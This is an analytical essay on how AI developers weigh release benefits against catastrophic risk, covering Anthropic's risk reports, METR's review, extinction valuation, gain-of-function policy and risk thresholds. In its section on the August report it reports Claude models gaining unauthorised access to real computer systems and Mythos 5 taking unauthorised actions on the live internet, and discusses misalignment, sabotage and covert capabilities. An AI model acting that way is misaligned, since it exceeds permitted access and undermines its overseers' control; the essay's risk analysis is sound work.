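Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not come close to replacing its researchers. The model had already reached the top scores on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% or at 0.1% would have given the same answer,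 but a 40% chance would not support a rating of "very low".

Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported afterwards that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found no sign of strong pressure on the five, but noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. According to the survey's introduction, Anthropic would use the survey to rule a dangerous capability in or out, but the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

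A more basic objection is that a survey about whether the model could fully replace researchers would not show whether it could dramatically speed up AI progress without fully replacing them. For example, AI systems could run and analyse every experiment while humans chose the overall direction.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. METR also noted that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic could not have had this evidence from public use before releasing the model. A reviewer deciding before release, using only the company's evidence, would probably have rejected the conclusion, as METR (2026) says it would have done.

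METR expected Anthropic to clarify the survey result, so it also published an updated review that dropped its criticism of the miscount and one minor criticism but kept its other significant criticisms. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which limited METR's independence. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. METR did not review the benefits or the other threats.

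### What changed by August

In April, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself, as very low for the newly announced Mythos Preview but higher than for earlier models. It said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. In the August report, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

| Threat | February rating | Rating in August or September |
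|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other serious misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible (biological risk as a whole) |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible (biological risk as a whole) |

The misalignment rating rose after several security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. All of these tests were deliberately run without the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

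According to The Next Web, Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but raised its risk rating to reflect uncertainty. This is the right approach for an expected value. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the added yearly risk is 0.001 percentage points, but sees a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the risk is 0.1 points. The expected risk is 0.0109 points, about 11 times the most likely figure.

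The argument behind the rating has a similar weakness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment assessment on eight claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Errors in the claims are therefore linked, so the claims do not provide eight separate layers of protection.

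The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards undermined the February report more. As the section on misuse described, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. The setting that turned them off also kept the conversations from being logged for review. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since revised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

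To look for misuse, Anthropic had another Claude model check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that there was a greater chance of similar problems it did not know about.

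The search is reassuring about these contractors but less informative about a general release. Even if the search would have caught every attacker, finding none among 50,000 people is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3 attackers in 50,000. At that rate, the hypothetical model's 50 million users would include about 3,000 attackers.

Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds between the two reports. In February, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups. Since May, it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic said its models might provide significant uplift to relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind, which may be true. But a reader who sees "threshold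 not met" in both reports could wrongly conclude that the models' abilities had hardly changed.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded again in August that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks. It may be right, since a benefit large enough to justify a low risk would also have justified a very low one. But the February report contains no figure for how much the benefits exceeded the risks, so readers cannot tell whether the revised risk offset a small fraction of that surplus or nearly all of it.

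### Who judges the benefits

Anthropic said in February that its argument about benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. This follows from the break-even calculation, because a larger added risk requires a larger benefit to offset it. As risks rise, it therefore becomes more important to measure the total benefit rather than just list examples.

According to Mowshowitz, the August list includes the delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to support some uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its publications on risk, and its backing for safety laws. He sees some merit in several of these but thinks they fall far short of what people had hoped for from the company. He writes of Anthropic's favourable conclusion, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He can still see both sides, because much depends on how Anthropic uses its position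 in the future.

Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to want figures, though it does not make the company's conclusion false. If Anthropic published its estimates, a sceptic could halve the benefits, double the risks and check whether the conclusion still held. This is impossible when the risk is given only as "low" and the benefits only as a list. The company's openness about its failures does help outsiders assess the risks, since they would not otherwise have known about the safeguard gap.

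Outside review could also help, but the policy requires it only when a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and contains redactions important to judging the risk. The trust may request a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report. Reviewers must assess the report's information and reasoning and may dispute any key claim, but their task does not specifically include assessing the benefits. Anthropic did have an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, review the August report's section on misalignment. The review criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but its own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

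A review may soon become more necessary. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic has activated part of its policy ahead of its initial public offering. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

### If others would release anyway

A developer can argue that refusing to release a model would achieve little because a rival would soon release something similar. This argument reduces the harm that the developer's own release adds, but it also reduces the benefit. If r is the probability that an equivalent model would appear at the same time anyway, then

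net benefit = (1 − r) × benefit − (1 − r) × harm = (1 − r) × (benefit − harm)

A release that fails the test without this adjustment still fails with it, but by less. Suppose the hypothetical model brings its users $10 billion a year and raises the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. The table shows the effect of a 90% chance that a rival would release an equivalent model.

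| What the developer discounts | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $15 billion | −$5 billion |
| The harm only | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Both | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

Discounting only the harm turns a loss of $5 billion into an apparent gain of $8.5 billion.

The two discounts should sometimes differ. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that one. A better-protected model then adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, while its users may still gain $1 billion beyond what the rival offers, so the release passes. For loss of control, the risk can warrant a smaller discount than the benefit, because a second model adds its own danger regardless of what the first one does. If it added 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, the expected harm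 would be $5 billion, compared with the same $1 billion of added benefit.

Anthropic's argument about its position in the industry adds a benefit that a rival's release would not replace. If another company took its place, the world would still have a capable chatbot but might lose Anthropic's safety research and its support for regulation. In the table's last row, those activities would have to be worth at least $500 million a year to make the release worthwhile, which means lowering the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least 0.005 percentage points after subtracting any increase from acceleration. This target is more useful than a general claim to be a responsible company. With only such a claim, several developers could each justify a risky release by regarding the others as less responsible.

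The argument is weakest for a company that is ahead of its rivals, because nobody else can yet release an equivalent model. Anthropic partly accounts for this in its policy. It promises to delay if it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world, but the promise does not apply to a leading model that falls below the threshold.

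### Other developers

Other leading developers gave benefits a smaller role in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February, says it is important to consider benefits, partly so that safeguards do not destroy them. But it also rules out releasing a model in its "high" risk category, whatever its benefits, until safeguards have reduced the risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September, calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Neither framework requires the company to publish a judgement that a model's benefits justify its risks.

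OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, likewise requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which is how a risk threshold is supposed to work. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI does not have to consider whether the rival's system has also reduced the benefit of releasing its own.

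## Weighing many small benefits against a rare catastrophe

The catastrophe in the running example costs $10 trillion, the equivalent of about 700,000 deaths. Some outcomes that worry AI developers would be far worse, and in the extreme case a loss of control could kill everyone. Including a loss that large may make the result of the calculation meaningless.

### What it would cost to lose everyone

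At $10 million a life, a round figure close to what US agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. That is more than 600 times the world's yearly output. The hypothetical model still brings its users $10 billion a year, so

break-even probability = $10 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 1 in 8 million a year

The earlier break-even probability of 0.1% was 8,000 times higher.

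An obvious objection is that the value of a statistical life is based on small risks, and nobody has a price for accepting certain death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, shows that the figure becomes hard to apply at much lower risks. It implies that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's output per person. Avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people could not raise.

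The break-even calculation holds despite this objection, because it only requires putting a value on small risks. A 1 in 8 million chance of extinction gives each person a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. Someone who values small risks at the usual rate would pay $1.25 to avoid that, and 8 billion such payments total $10 billion. The $80 quadrillion figure is a by-product of the multiplication, and nobody has to believe that it is the price of humanity. The method becomes unreliable when the added probability reaches about 1 percent, because incomes then limit what people can pay to avoid the risk, while the amount they would demand to accept it keeps rising.

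The figure is also doubtful because it uses an American value of $10 million per life, and most people are much poorer than Americans. If the worldwide average were $2 million, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 1.6 million, but the analyst would then be counting a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than a death in a rich one.

Adding up what people would pay for their own safety also leaves out whatever makes extinction worse than 8 billion separate deaths. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people intuitively disagree. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest that the two differ partly because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction.

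Future people are the largest omission. In one version of his 2025 model, Jones includes one future generation as large as the present one and counts each of its lives as twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss and lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 24 million. Including a thousand generations would lower it much further, and data on what people pay for safety cannot determine how many to include.

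### How little a clean record can show

A developer might hope to show that the added risk is below the break-even probability by pointing to years of safe operation. If a system has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n independent system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a yearly risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 system-years

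Ruling out 1 in 8 million would take about 24 million system-years.

This requirement is harder to meet than it looks because the system-years must be independent. If a model has a hidden flaw, all of its copies have it, so 50 million people using one model for a year provide closer to one system-year than 50 million. With ten separate models in use at a time, collecting 3,000 system-years would take three centuries. Even those ten would not be fully independent, since developers use similar training methods and data. Developers also replace their models within months, so most of a long record would describe systems no longer in use. Extinction adds a further problem, because any record that someone is alive to read will show no extinction, however high the risk was.

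The developer therefore has to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare this with drug regulation. Regulators know what liver damage looks like, so the open question about a new drug is how often it causes such damage. Frontier AI may cause catastrophes that nobody has thought of, and analysts cannot estimate the probability of an event they cannot describe.

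Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to correct both exaggerated fears and complacency, though they accept that it cannot remove the deeper uncertainty. The exercise would probably help a developer find risks missing from its list. But the probabilities would still be judgements, and underwriters make better estimates when they have a history of claims to work from.

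### When the argument itself may be wrong

Without a record to rely on, the developer has to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs also covers the case in which it is not:

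P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates that its model adds a yearly risk of one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The reviewer's estimate is

(0.000001 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

The reviewer's answer is a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the developer refined its calculation and got one in a trillion, the reviewer's answer would still be 0.1%. That equals the break-even probability for the $10 trillion catastrophe and is 8,000 times the break-even probability for extinction.

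Error rates in published research suggest that a 10% chance of a flaw is not too harsh an assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only serious errors that somebody notices, so the true rate of flaws is higher. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription. Safety arguments for AI are newer than research of this kind, and in the one it reviewed, METR found a missing survey answer counted as a "no".

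Papers on the economics of AI risk have also contained errors. In one scenario, Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should tolerate an extinction risk of 0.28%, but their text gives the figure as 0.0028%. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), which extends Jones's work, carries an August 2025 correction for a coding error that had hidden cases in which pausing AI development was the best choice.

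Ord and colleagues sort errors by whether they affect the theory, the model or the calculation. In a misuse argument, the theory might be that novices fail because they lack practical skill, and the model might estimate the number of successful attacks from the uplift. The calculation would be the spreadsheet, and checking it would not show whether the theory is correct.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. But when the claimed risk is already close to zero, there is hardly any room below it, so nearly every correction is upwards.

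The weak point in the formula is the risk of catastrophe assumed if the argument is flawed. A system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed, so this risk may be very low. If the reviewer put it at 0.01% instead of 1%, the total would fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%. The reviewer cannot take this number from the developer's argument, because it applies only if that argument is flawed, and so needs a separate estimate of how dangerous such systems are.

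The same issue arose over the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake, so the figure is little help in judging how worried to be.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 10% chance of a flaw and either would be enough on its own, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the reviewer's estimate drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment are linked, so they don't justify the full reduction.

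### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the loss has had a fixed size. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers what happens when the size is uncertain too. His "dismal theorem" has four premises, which in plain terms are:

1. The severity of the worst outcomes depends on a quantity that nobody knows well, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.
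2. The available data are too limited to pin this quantity down, so the probability of ever larger losses falls only slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. Nobody can set a firm upper limit on the damage, so people's consumption might fall arbitrarily close to zero.
4. The harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

If all four conditions hold, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then give up almost anything to reduce the risk, and cost-benefit analysis cannot rank the options. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends on the cap.

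A simplified version shows why the tail matters even when the loss has a limit. Suppose a release adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $10 trillion loss. A loss ten times larger is ten times less likely in the fat tail below and a hundred times less likely in the thin tail.

| Loss | Fat tail: added probability (points) | Expected loss | Thin tail: added probability (points) | Expected loss |
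|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.05 | $5 billion | 0.05 | $5 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.005 | $5 billion | 0.0005 | $500 million |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.0005 | $5 billion | 0.000005 | $50 million |
| $10 quadrillion | 0.00005 | $5 billion | 0.00000005 | $5 million |
| Total | | $20 billion | | About $5.6 billion |

If the benefit is $10 billion, the release passes with the thin tail and fails with the fat one, even though the two columns differ only in probabilities far too small for anyone to check. Each further row would add another $5 billion to the fat-tail total.

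Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. The fourth premise is an especially strong assumption because it implies that people would pay any amount to avoid the slightest chance of losing everything, yet people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy coffee. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and its badness is finite, the expected loss is also finite.

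Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim of an infinite loss, but the worry behind that claim remains. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. Even when the sum is finite, a developer still has to choose where the tail ends and how fast it thins, and the table shows that this choice can determine the result.

Some people object that if a tiny probability of a huge loss can block a release, anyone could block any release by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Jones, 2023) replies that this objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This is a good reply for AI as a whole, but a single release may contribute only a minute share of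 that risk, in which case the objection has some force.

### Models that set growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. Jones (2023) models an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. In this model, society should go ahead if AI raises expected welfare.

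The result depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling no matter how rich people become. Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question with growth of 30% a year. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that is acceptable under each model.

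| Model | Coefficient of about 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |

Because of the ceiling, Jones finds that even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1% at a coefficient of 2. But longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer, so if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

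At a coefficient of 2, the two models differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they use different values for being alive. Jones starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at bare subsistence is worth no more than death. Their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption at a coefficient of 1.5 and 47,000 times at 2. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much, so Jones's figures are the better guide at these coefficients.

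Both sets of figures apply to a transformation of the whole economy, so a developer can't use them to determine the acceptable risk of a single release. Under Jones's approach, a small gain justifies an added risk of extinction only if the permanent percentage increase in everyone's consumption is at least six times the added probability of extinction. The hypothetical model's $10 billion is roughly 0.01% of world output. Even if that gain were permanent and spread over everyone, it would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 1 in 60,000. A developer that cited the 4.9% to support a release would be counting the benefits of all current and future AI systems as benefits of that release.

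Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI, assuming that AI development continues. If the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove half of it, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is 8.1%. But in a third of those simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is very low or spending does too little to reduce it.

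*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the sacrifice made for safety in lost customer services, which is closer to a developer's actual choice. In the model, a lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. Over 18 months of rapid progress, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received, and the lab uses that computing power for safety research, most heavily at the start. The probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more pessimistic version. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from a scenario built on people's judgements of risk. They suggest that giving up a modest share of benefits spread across many customers could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, if safety research works as well as the scenario assumes.

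### Delay also costs lives

One argument against caution starts from the strong effect that longer lives have in Jones's model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far beyond human ability might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

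(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 1,400 years do nearly all the work. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The model compares only launching now with never launching, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety improves. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies in each year of waiting. Leaving aside discounting and quality of life, another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5% in relative terms, for example from 80% to just over 82%. In many of his scenarios, the best delay is a few years or less. He favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the real system to study.

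The daily death toll also gives a break-even figure for delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.078 points. The lower figure may be more realistic for the first years, since new treatments take time to test and to reach patients.

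A developer would have trouble adding this term to a net-benefit case because its size depends on a very uncertain probability. At $10 million a life, one day's deaths cost $1.7 trillion. If the hypothetical model had a 1% chance of bringing the end of those deaths forward by a day, the expected benefit would be $17 billion, more than its users gain in a year. At a 0.01% chance, it would be $170 million. Nobody has a way to tell which probability is closer to the truth. The developer would also have to count the harm from speeding things up, because the dangerous launch would come sooner and leave less time for safety research.

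Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster progress can reduce cumulative risk when stagnation is also dangerous. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out future generations on purpose, and including them can reverse his conclusion. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he was isolating one part of a complicated question and does not claim that counting only existing people is the right view. Within that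 limit, the paper establishes that delay loses lives, and that the benefits of waiting have to outweigh that loss. It does not establish how releasing one system would change the number of lives lost.

### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed

Even a complete sum would not settle whether gains to some people can justify a risk of death to others. If a life is valued at $10 million, the users' 50 million gains of $200, which total $10 billion, would offset 1,000 expected deaths a year.

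This would be easier to defend if the risk fell only on the users. Each user would face a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in return for $200, a trade that the value of a statistical life implies people would make. The total would then be a sum of choices that the users might have made for themselves.

However, most of the people exposed to a catastrophe are not users. Someone who dies has a far stronger complaint than any user who would have missed out on $200, no matter how many users there are. Some philosophers conclude that small gains can never outweigh deaths, however many people receive them. Taken strictly, this would rule out delivery vans, which make life more convenient for many people but kill some pedestrians.

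A more workable version compares each person's prospects in advance. A pedestrian faces a very small risk from vans and benefits from deliveries too. A non-user who faces a 1 in 8 million chance of dying in an extinction has a complaint worth about $1.25, less than a user's $200. On this view, small gains can justify a small enough risk. But deaths from vans happen separately, and survivors can compensate families and change the rules, which nobody could do after an extinction.

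Any compensation would therefore have to be paid beforehand. Suppose the hypothetical model adds a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 16 million. Its users could pay everyone in the world about 63 cents a year, for a total of $5 billion, and still keep half of their gain. Everyone would then gain in expectation. No developer makes such payments, so a positive net benefit means only that the winners could compensate the others.

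People also differ in how much risk they would accept for the same gain. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption to an average American but only 2.5 times to someone who consumes half as much, so the poorer person would accept more than twice the risk for the same percentage gain. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed. This depends on the benefits reaching them, because a sick person who cannot afford the new medicine shares the risk of the launch but gains little.

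Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient chooses to have an operation, while a launch would put everyone at risk whether or not they agreed. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who they think are unusually willing to gamble with humanity's survival. Competition may also push these people to take the risk. Even if every estimate in their net-benefit case were accurate, they could be accepting a risk that most people would refuse.

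Requiring everyone's agreement is impractical because one refusal would stop any technology that puts strangers at risk. People who die waiting for a cure have not agreed to the delay either. A vote would be fairer than leaving the choice to a company, but a majority could still impose the risk on a minority, and children and future generations would have no say.

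## Deciding when the balance cannot be calculated

The US government has already tried to weigh diffuse benefits against a small chance of catastrophe when funding gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The results can help people develop vaccines and monitor for dangerous new strains, but a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. The government stopped funding some of this work and paid for a long study of its risks and benefits, but still had to decide without a figure for the net benefit.

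### The gain-of-function assessment

The pause began in October 2014 and covered research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of the federal advisory board on biosecurity (NSABB, 2016). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016, draft report).

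Gryphon Scientific used a different method for each part of the problem. Casagrande's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) lists a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of theft and misuse, and a benefit assessment. For accidents, the team modelled how likely various events were to start an outbreak and how severe the outbreak would be. It described the benefits mostly in words, relying partly on interviews. Gryphon's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) includes questions for public health officials and for people who monitor viruses for pandemic risk.

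Even the accident figures could not be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation. Gryphon found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so it concentrated on how much altering a virus would change the risk compared with a natural one. Suppose an alteration makes a virus ten times as likely to cause a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. If the natural virus has a one-in-a-million chance of causing that pandemic each year, the alteration adds $90 million to the expected annual loss. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds $9 billion. The benefit needed to justify the work is then 100 times as large, even though the alteration multiplies the risk by the same amount.

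Outside critics had little time to check any of this. Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to comment on a report of about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents, where he could work from Gryphon's own numbers. A critic of the benefit assessment had far less to recalculate. NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) asked whether the study had overstated or understated any risks or benefits, but there was no common unit in which to answer.

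The policy that followed replaced the calculation with a list of conditions. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause and began requiring a special review of proposals likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. They had no formula for weighing the benefits against the risks. NIH staff decided which proposals to refer for review, and they referred only a handful. M-25-21 shares this weakness because agencies classify their own AI systems.

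In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy that would take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing one. In just over ten years, the government had gone from a pause to case-by-case judgement and back to a pause, and nobody had produced a new estimate of the net benefit.

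The government could impose both pauses simply by withholding grants. It does not fund the leading AI models, so it would need a law to impose a pause on their developers. Whoever decides also needs a rule for cases in which the balance can't be calculated. Four options are a risk threshold, staged release, precaution and approval by an outside body.

### A risk threshold before any benefit

Under a threshold-first rule, the decision-maker weighs benefits only for releases whose risk is below a fixed level. Radiation protection has worked this way for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, has three principles:

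1. Justification: a use of radiation must do more good than harm.
2. Optimisation: the people responsible must keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
3. Dose limits: no individual may receive more than a set dose from all regulated sources together, which for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

A use has to satisfy all three. A toy containing a trace of radioactive material fails on justification, however small the dose, because it does too little good. A valuable power station fails if it would expose its neighbours to more than the dose limit. The limits do not apply to patients, who may receive several millisieverts from one scan, because they also receive the benefit. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe are like the power station's neighbours, in that they would bear a risk taken mainly for the benefit of others.

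Because the limit covers all sources together, regulators give each new source only a part of it. Doing the same for AI models would prevent ten models that each add a little risk from together doubling it. If society would accept an added yearly risk of 0.01 percentage points from all models combined, a regulator could allow each of ten models 0.001 points. The regulator would then have to decide what to do if an eleventh developer applies.

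*Affirmative safety* gives illustrative risk thresholds for AI, including 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Such thresholds are hard to interpret until the regulator specifies whether they apply to each model or each company, and over what period.

A threshold makes the benefit easier to prove. If the hypothetical model's added risk is below 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe is below $100 million a year, or $2 for each of the 50 million users. The developer no longer has to show that users gain $200 each. Even the $20 they gain over the next-best product is ten times what is needed, so a rough survey might be enough. A threshold also prevents a developer from using an optimistic estimate of benefits to justify a serious risk.

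Whoever sets the threshold still needs some idea of what a catastrophe would cost. At the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for the deaths of everyone alive, a risk of 1 in 100,000 has an expected cost of $800 billion a year, 80 times the users' total gain. The same threshold is therefore strict for a pandemic but lax for extinction. Setting a threshold amounts to doing a cost-benefit calculation in advance for a typical model, and the result may be wrong for an unusual one. For example, a model that could cure a common cancer would be refused at a risk of 1.1 in 100,000, while a slightly better chatbot could pass at 0.9 in 100,000.

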